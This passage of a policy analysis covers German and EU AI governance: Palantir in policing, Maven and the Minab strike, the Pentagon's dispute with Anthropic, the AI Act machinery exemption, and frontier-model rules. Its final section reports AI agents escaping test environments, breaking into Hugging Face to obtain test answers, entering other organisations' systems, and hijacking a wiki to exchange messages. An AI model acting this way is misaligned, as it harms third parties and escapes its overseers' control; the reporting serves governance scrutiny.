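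The other states are leaving more slowly, if at all. Bavaria says it cannot do without VeRA until a German or European replacement exists. Its contract runs until April 2027 and can be extended by a year up to four times. Baden-Württemberg has a €25 million contract until 2030, and its coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats wants a European alternative by then. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware* reports that members of the Greens voted in July to stop using Palantir. The state parliament, however, rejected a Social Democratic motion for an immediate exit. In December the state still planned to have the software running before the end of the year, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg*.

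The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has publicly said that European sovereignty counts in the selection, but he has refused to rule Palantir out. taz's *Überwachungssoftware Palantir* lists security officials who would prefer another supplier, including the heads of the Federal Criminal Police Office and the domestic intelligence service. A Green member of parliament also counts three cabinet ministers as opponents, including Wildberger. In May 2026 the domestic intelligence service decided against Palantir, and Deutschlandfunk's *Technologische Souveränität* (2026) reports that the federal government promised to prioritise open-source and European products for the police.

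### What the Bundeswehr wants instead

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, like what Palantir's software can do but do not want the company to have access to their data. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads their cyber force, said in April 2026 that NATO uses Maven, which Palantir employees operate there, and that Germany benefits from the results. He called it "unimaginable" at present to give industry staff access to Germany's national data, according to wallstreet-online's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software*. Palantir replied that customers can install and run its software without company staff on site, as naanoo's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen* reports. If so, Daum's practical objection may be negotiable, but the political objection is not.

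By September the Bundeswehr was examining 30 offers for software that analyses battlefield data in real time. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and a full alternative to Palantir in mid-2028, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026). Most of the bidders are German, including the sensor maker Hensoldt, which is working with Helsing, a German company that develops military AI.

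The German government clearly has no general objection to military AI. Helsing has already delivered other software to the Bundeswehr. In November it gave the procurement office the source code of a mission system for a combat aircraft programme, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). Having the code should make it easier for the state to inspect the system and to change suppliers later. The Bundeswehr also plans to spend about €50 million on an AI tool that collects and analyses publicly accessible information from the internet, according to hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026).

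### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has gone much further in using such software in war. Maven combines more than 150 data sources to help commanders choose targets and direct operations. The Pentagon's contract for it began at $480 million in 2024 and has grown to almost $1.3 billion through 2029.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from a neighbouring military base. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

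The information about Maven's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously about that investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the site went into Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took minutes, and some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Other outlets repeat the same Bloomberg reporting, so they do not independently corroborate it.

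Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says that it is not responsible for the underlying data. After the strike it added functions that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. That suggests a useful check was missing, but it does not show that Palantir had promised one. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Connecting the two might have saved the children in Minab, whereas German judges worried about police software that links too much data.

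After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration had built up teams of specialists to prevent civilian harm, a safeguard unrelated to software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and the team at the command responsible for the Iran strikes shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, though a review might not have caught the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's report as non-binding, and the White House dismissed it.

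Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Thubron attributes the dispute to Anthropic's demand for assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied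 to foreign adversaries. Contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their military work.

The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the company's motives were irrelevant. It also held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised.

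That is close to what Neubaur said about Palantir. Both governments fear that a supplier, or someone with power over it, could interfere with a tool that the state's security depends on, and the Pentagon applied this reasoning to an American company. The evidence for the Pentagon's fear was thin in one respect. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

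The two countries differ more in who set the limits in these disputes. German judges told legislators what the police may do with data, and the ruling applies whether the police buy from Palantir or Celonis. Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, and the Pentagon could respond by finding another supplier. Even people who admire Anthropic's conditions might prefer that elected legislators decide such questions.

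Many Americans share the worry about how the state uses AI. In October the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

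## Germany's campaign to take machinery out of the AI Act

The German government wanted looser limits on AI in factories, and in 2026 it got part of what it asked for. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to AI in toys and lifts, but not to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write similar duties into the EU's law on machine safety by August 2028.

This exemption is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that also postponed the high-risk duties in general and banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Commission's original proposal did not exempt machinery. German industry asked for the exemption, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, pushed for it himself.

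### One robot arm, two laws

Suppose a German company sells robot arms to car factories. A camera films the floor around each arm, and an AI system stops the arm when it detects a person. If the AI misses someone, the arm may hit them.

Before the Omnibus, the company had to prepare for two EU laws. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines of all kinds. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. In this example, the arm meets both conditions.

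The Act lists these product laws in two sections of its Annex I. For products in Section A, such as toys, the AI Act's duties apply on top of the product law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU adds corresponding AI requirements to the sector's own law over time. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The main dispute was over how much the two laws overlapped. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal position paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposing the move, compares the two laws' requirements, mainly on quality management.

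| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Concerns manufacturing | Also covers the development of the AI system |
| Risk management | A general principle, outside the quality management system | Part of the quality management system |
| Data | Nothing specific | Rules for the data's whole life cycle |
| Products already sold | A register of complaints | A system for monitoring them in use |
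| Failures | Immediate corrective action | Procedures for reporting serious incidents |
| Managers | Their responsibilities and powers | An explicit accountability framework |

Even without the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation would have required the robot company to fix a dangerous arm. Only the AI Act would have required it to report a serious incident caused by the AI, or to follow rules on the images used to train the AI. The three governments chose these examples to support their case, but the two laws do differ in these ways.

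The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, requires the Commission to close most of these gaps by amending the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, activity logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. If the Commission does this faithfully, the company will have much the same duties as under the AI Act, but in one law.

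However, the list leaves out the AI Act's obligations for businesses that use high-risk systems, so the car factory that buys the arm will not have to meet them.

Until the new rules apply, the robot company has to follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands. If it meets the technical standards written for the AI Act, authorities will presume that its AI also meets the machinery law's AI requirements, at least until machinery has AI standards of its own. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to assess the risks now, according to the state of science and technology, rather than wait for standards, because they could otherwise be liable for damage.

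The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" for all products, including machinery. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a robot arm faster or more convenient doesn't have one. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so software that plans the arm's movements could still count if an error might swing the arm into a worker. Companies and authorities will probably argue about such cases.

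The AI Act's rule for classifying systems still applies to products in Section B, so the robot's AI stays high-risk, but a different law will set its maker's duties. *AI Act Omnibus*, an article by the Federation of German Industries (BDI), therefore oversimplifies when it says that AI under the Machinery Regulation will no longer automatically count as high-risk.

### From a delay to an exemption

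The idea came from industry. In June 2025 the digital association Bitkom (2025) proposed that the Act treat all products in Annex I as it treats those in Section B. The German government's first list of requests was long but more cautious about changing the law's structure. According to the Council of the EU, Germany submitted its position paper on 23 October 2025.

heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes the contents. Berlin wanted to delay the high-risk duties by a year, scrap the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights and let researchers test AI in real conditions without the Act's duties. It also wanted to extend a concession for firms with fewer than ten employees to those with up to 249, which would cover about 99 percent of EU companies. The paper complained that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation defined the same terms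 differently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*, adds that the ministry wanted existing testing bodies to check AI as well.

Yet Germany also warned against any fundamental change to the Act's structure, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup*. Denmark, which then chaired the Council, was calling for a sweeping overhaul. By the following April, Germany wanted to move whole industries out of the general law, which Denmark was now defending.

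A Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November showed where Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, disagreed. Henrich reports in *Merz* that Macron wanted rules favouring European companies and a digital tax. Merz was warier of state intervention and preferred private investment and less regulation. Macron spoke of making existing laws clearer and simpler, which was less than Merz wanted. When a journalist asked Wildberger, the digital minister, whether German policy should become more American or more French, he answered that Germany was on "team innovation".

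The disagreement had limits. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reports that both governments supported the Commission's plan to simplify digital law, which the Commission presented the day after the summit. In February 2026 they were among ten countries that asked for clarity on how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Spain was another of the ten but later opposed the exemption, so asking for clearer rules did not necessarily mean wanting machinery taken out of the Act.

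Merz increased his demands in March. After a meeting of EU leaders on the 19th, he said there would be a comprehensive review of the AI Act, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Merz will KI-Verordnung komplett auf den Prüfstand stellen* (2026). He wanted Europeans to have the same chances to develop AI and start companies as people in the United States or China. He declined to comment on individual provisions, such as the transparency duties due in August.

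On 19 April, at the opening of the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, Merz promised to try to free industrial AI from the "too narrow corset" of the AI Act, heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reports. He argued that Brussels had planned the law years earlier, before anyone could foresee how widely companies would use AI. Gunther Kegel, president of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, had asked for this exemption, according to Rinke, writing for Reuters.

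Two days later the Bundesregierung (2026) set out its position to the Bundesrat in milder terms. It said it wanted to end double regulation in heavily regulated industries and have companies prove compliance through the procedures they already used, partly to avoid queues at testing bodies. It also said it did not want to lower protection.

Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain signed a paper warning that Germany's plan would bring deregulation instead of simplification, according to the Croatian news site tportal's summary of a Politico report. Diplomats said that Greece, Portugal, Romania and Latvia supported the paper. Wildberger, by contrast, complained that the proposals under discussion did not go far enough.

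### The deal of 7 May

Parliament's negotiating position went further than the eventual exemption. It would have taken all twelve groups of regulated products, from toys to medical devices, out of the AI Act's direct scope. Most member states opposed this, and talks collapsed over it at the end of April.

In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) gives Merz much of the credit for reviving the plan. She says he personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, over the objections of his Social Democratic coalition partners. France and Italy came to support Germany, and the Commission softened its initially firm opposition. Caroli also mentions an allegation that the European People's Party, the centre-right group to which Merz's party belongs, was taking cues from the German government. At 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, the negotiators agreed to exempt machinery and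 keep the other eleven product groups in the Act.

One negotiator, quoted by Agence Europe, denied that the exemption for machinery was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained of confusion about the rules for machines. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* names the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML and Siemens among the companies that had asked for the exemption. The Dutch government, however, had signed the paper against the German plan.

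In a speech to ZVEI on 20 May, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, Merz (2026) credited his government with pushing to largely exempt machines from the AI Act. He said that Germany could now make full use of AI in this industry.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Lawmakers hurried largely because many of the AI Act's high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

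### The case for the exemption

Siemens wanted an end to double regulation, which ZVEI and BDI also complained about. Machine makers already have to show that their products are safe, and the AI Act would have added a second set of requirements with its own vocabulary. The European associations Orgalim and DIGITALEUROPE also complained of overlaps and inconsistencies.

It is unclear how much the AI Act would have duplicated the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus's preamble says that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, but also that applying it together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". The Act already allowed companies to build checks on AI into their existing risk and quality management. But companies still had to work out which of their procedures satisfied both laws, and that uncertainty costs money even where the laws require the same thing.

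The German AI association KIBV (2026) cites a Commission projection of up to €1 billion a year in administrative savings. This figure is little help in judging the machinery exemption, because the Commission's proposal did not include that exemption. BDI's article on the deal gives no estimate for machinery either.

Industry had a stronger case when it complained of missing standards. These translate general legal requirements into technical steps, so that a manufacturer knows, for example, how to demonstrate that an AI system is robust. The EU's standards bodies had not finished them, and several countries were late in setting up their authorities. The Omnibus gives both as reasons for postponing the duties. But missing standards are a reason to postpone the duties for every sector, as the EU did, and not a reason to take machinery out of the Act while medical devices stay in it.

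### The case against

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who negotiated on AI, warned that moving rules into separate industries would split the common framework into several parallel sets of rules. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, expects this to cause legal uncertainty and more paperwork. For example, a company that makes both industrial robots and medical devices will have to follow AI requirements under two sets of rules. TÜV organisations also have a financial interest in the rules because they earn money by testing products, but this objection does not depend on that interest.

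Denmark, Slovenia and Spain pointed to a difference between the two sections of Annex I. In a Section B industry such as aviation, a public authority usually has to approve a product before anyone can sell it. Section A products generally rely on certification against standards, which the manufacturer is responsible for meeting. Machinery has now moved to Section B, but it will not necessarily get a system of approvals like aviation's. The case for leaving AI to an industry's own law is weaker where no public authority checks products before sale.

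They also argued that the exemption would worsen the shortage of standards. Europe's standards bodies were writing general AI standards for every industry, and one on quality management had already reached public consultation. Separate rules for machines could require another round of standards writing. TÜV-Verband fears that Europe will lose the chance to lead the world in industrial AI standards. The final law eases the immediate problem by letting machine makers use the AI Act's standards, but a second set could still be required later.

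The Machinery Regulation currently lacks rules on training data and on reporting serious AI incidents, which supports critics' claim that the change would weaken protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article describes the wait until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo".

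However, high-risk AI in other products does not have to meet the AI Act's duties before August 2028 either. The exemption will leave AI in machinery less strictly regulated than AI in other products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules, or if Parliament or the Council blocks them. The Commission has already begun work on the delegated act, according to Social Europe. The act's text will be much better evidence of whether protection has fallen than the promises either side made in May.

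Other industries could still get relief. Where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission can limit the Act's matching duties, and it has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC sees this as a back door for deregulation. The law forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but companies and consumer groups will disagree about what counts as equivalent protection.

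Industry was not fully satisfied either. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical device makers. BDI still sees overlaps in many sectors. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time for itself. Caroli also finds the Act's core requirements largely unchanged, but she thinks the outcome is reasonably balanced.

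### New dates and a new ban

For most companies, the delays matter more than the machinery exemption. The deadline for high-risk systems with sensitive uses moved back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk AI in products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. Germany had asked for a one-year delay in both cases.

Some products can stay exempt even longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products but also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

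Berlin got several smaller things it had asked for. Small and medium-sized firms can use simplified quality management that had been reserved for the very smallest firms. Testing bodies already approved under product law can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months without a separate approval under the AI Act. On the public register, companies got only a shorter form. They must still enter systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider harmless.

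The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect. Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised deepfakes within days. Parliament and the member states responded with a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Caroli reports that the left in Parliament used much of its political capital on the ban, expecting the Commission and the member states to stop the exemptions for industry, which they nearly failed to do.

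Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell an AI system intended to make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Using a system for this purpose is also illegal. A provider that has taken adequate precautions does not break the law just because someone gets around them, but it must respond when it learns of the misuse.

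Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that the restriction to "identifiable" people will leave loopholes.

### How this differs from deregulation in Washington

Merz's complaint in March that Europeans lacked the chances open to Americans resembled White House rhetoric. German machine makers, like the American tech industry, objected to having to follow several sets of rules. But Washington has been trying to override state AI laws without a comprehensive federal law to replace them, whereas Germany left the AI Act in force and accepted an obligation to recreate most of its requirements for machines in other rules. If the Commission keeps to its timetable, German robot makers will still have binding AI duties in 2028.

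American deregulation helps the companies that develop general models, while Berlin was mainly trying to help companies that put AI into industrial products. Germany had resisted binding rules for foundation model developers in 2023, but in its October 2025 paper it asked only for a different test of which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Its reason was that the existing test relied mainly on the computing power used in training. A new test could bring some models under the stricter duties and release others from them.

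In its April 2026 statement, the German government asked the EU to confirm that simple statistical methods, such as linear regression, are not AI under the Act. That would help a German factory or bank with old forecasting software, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The government did not ask for lighter duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

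## Rules for frontier AI developers in Europe and the United States

Germany resisted the EU's rules for frontier developers in 2023 and left them largely alone in 2026. The rules had their first serious test that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. European and American law differ on whom the companies had to tell, how soon, and what officials could do next.

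### The 2023 plan for codes of conduct

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy agreed on a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have had to produce model cards, which give basic information about a model. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that the three governments wanted no penalties at first.

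They argued that the AI Act should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself, because the risks lay in the uses. They also objected to "un-tested norms", according to TechInformed. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, thought Europe could compete at the top only if it regulated this way. Two European developers of foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris, had pressed for the change.

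Critics answered that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an AI Act weakened in this way would be remembered as a historic failure. Another, practical objection was that rules covering only the uses of a model put the burden on the firm less able to carry it, because a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or repair its flaws.

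In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed regulating foundation models through codes of conduct. The deal reached on the AI Act the next month included binding duties for these models instead, and left a smaller role for a code. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, but the duties apply whether they sign or not.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to cover the largest models.

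The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside experts can prompt this by sending the Commission an alert, which a simple majority of the panel must approve.

Computing power is easy to measure but is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of it. Germany made a similar complaint in October 2025 when it requested a different test of systemic risk.

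Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, manage their risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and "loss of control", meaning AI that acts outside human control.

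The Code of Practice turns these duties into concrete steps in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. According to the law firm WSGR, it can demand documents, test models, order corrections and, in serious cases, make a developer withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

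The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. They can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission generally has five years to impose a fine.

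The staff behind these powers is small. Pisonero Hernández puts the number working on AI safety at 40 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that enforces the rules for frontier models.

The AI Office moved quickly to send its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

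### What American states require

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

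New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

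The White House wants to override state laws like SB 53, but neither its December 2025 order nor its March 2026 framework repeals any of them, so SB 53 still applied to OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

On 2 June 2026 the administration issued another executive order on AI. Ten days later, an export directive suspended access to two Anthropic models until the end of the month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The federal government can therefore act quickly against a particular model, but developers still have no general federal duty to report incidents.

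Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require risk management, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. It grew out of a discussion draft from June.

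The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Federal officials could step in during an emergency. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but that power does not stop a developer from running an unsold model in its own laboratory.

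### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had used OpenAI's models.

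Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

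These incidents pose a problem for the 2023 paper's argument. No customer had applied the models to anything, so a law that regulated only applications would not have covered the danger.

The table compares the reporting rules. The Act's own deadline is vague, and the five-day limit comes from the Code of Practice.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
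| How fast | "Without undue delay"; five days for a cybersecurity breach under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts | "Serious incidents" | Mostly incidents that cause death, injury or very large damage | Same definition as California |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| In force in July 2026 | Duties yes, fines from 2 August | Yes | No |

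A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. California's penalties are much smaller, and the companies may not have been required to report to California at all.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the incident definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind that the attack on Hugging Face did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

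The OpenAI case might meet each of those conditions, but none is certain. The models bypassed restrictions, but whether they deceived anyone is debatable. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since little money was lost and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident points to greater danger, so the law should not make developers settle that question first.

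Even a mandatory report would have given California little information, because existing state laws require hardly more than the date and a short summary. Officials would not necessarily have learned how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI had instructed the models, or how long the company took to notice the incident. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover unreleased models and include investigative powers. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) asked Congress to investigate, arguing that companies still largely decide how they test models and what they disclose.

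Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide problems if a report automatically brought punishment or a shutdown. Anthropic searched for its incidents voluntarily, and neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. If a law punished such searches, companies could easily do fewer of them. But Laseter's concern is mainly about penalties for what a company reports, and it is a weak reason to let companies not report at all.

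### What Brussels learned

Commission officials said on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. The Commission had published a template for such reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

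It is less clear whether OpenAI acted in time. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company later acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models reach the internet in late May. If that was already a serious incident, OpenAI was weeks late. If the deadline ran only from the break-in at Hugging Face, or from OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, the company may have met it.

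In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out another weakness in the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm but has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without doing measurable damage.

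Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki. The Next Web cites a Commission spokesman who confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. It also describes a May case in which OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report of that case. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit.

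Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" rather narrowly. The Act leaves room for this reading because it does not say clearly how serious an incident has to be. A reporting deadline will not help if a company does not notice its own agents' behaviour, as happened with the wiki.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission's AI Office has since judged the documents that both companies volunteered to be insufficient and sent the companies requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, summarising Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called a special meeting of the expert panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

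Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that formal proceedings may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether the incidents affected EU-based organisations.

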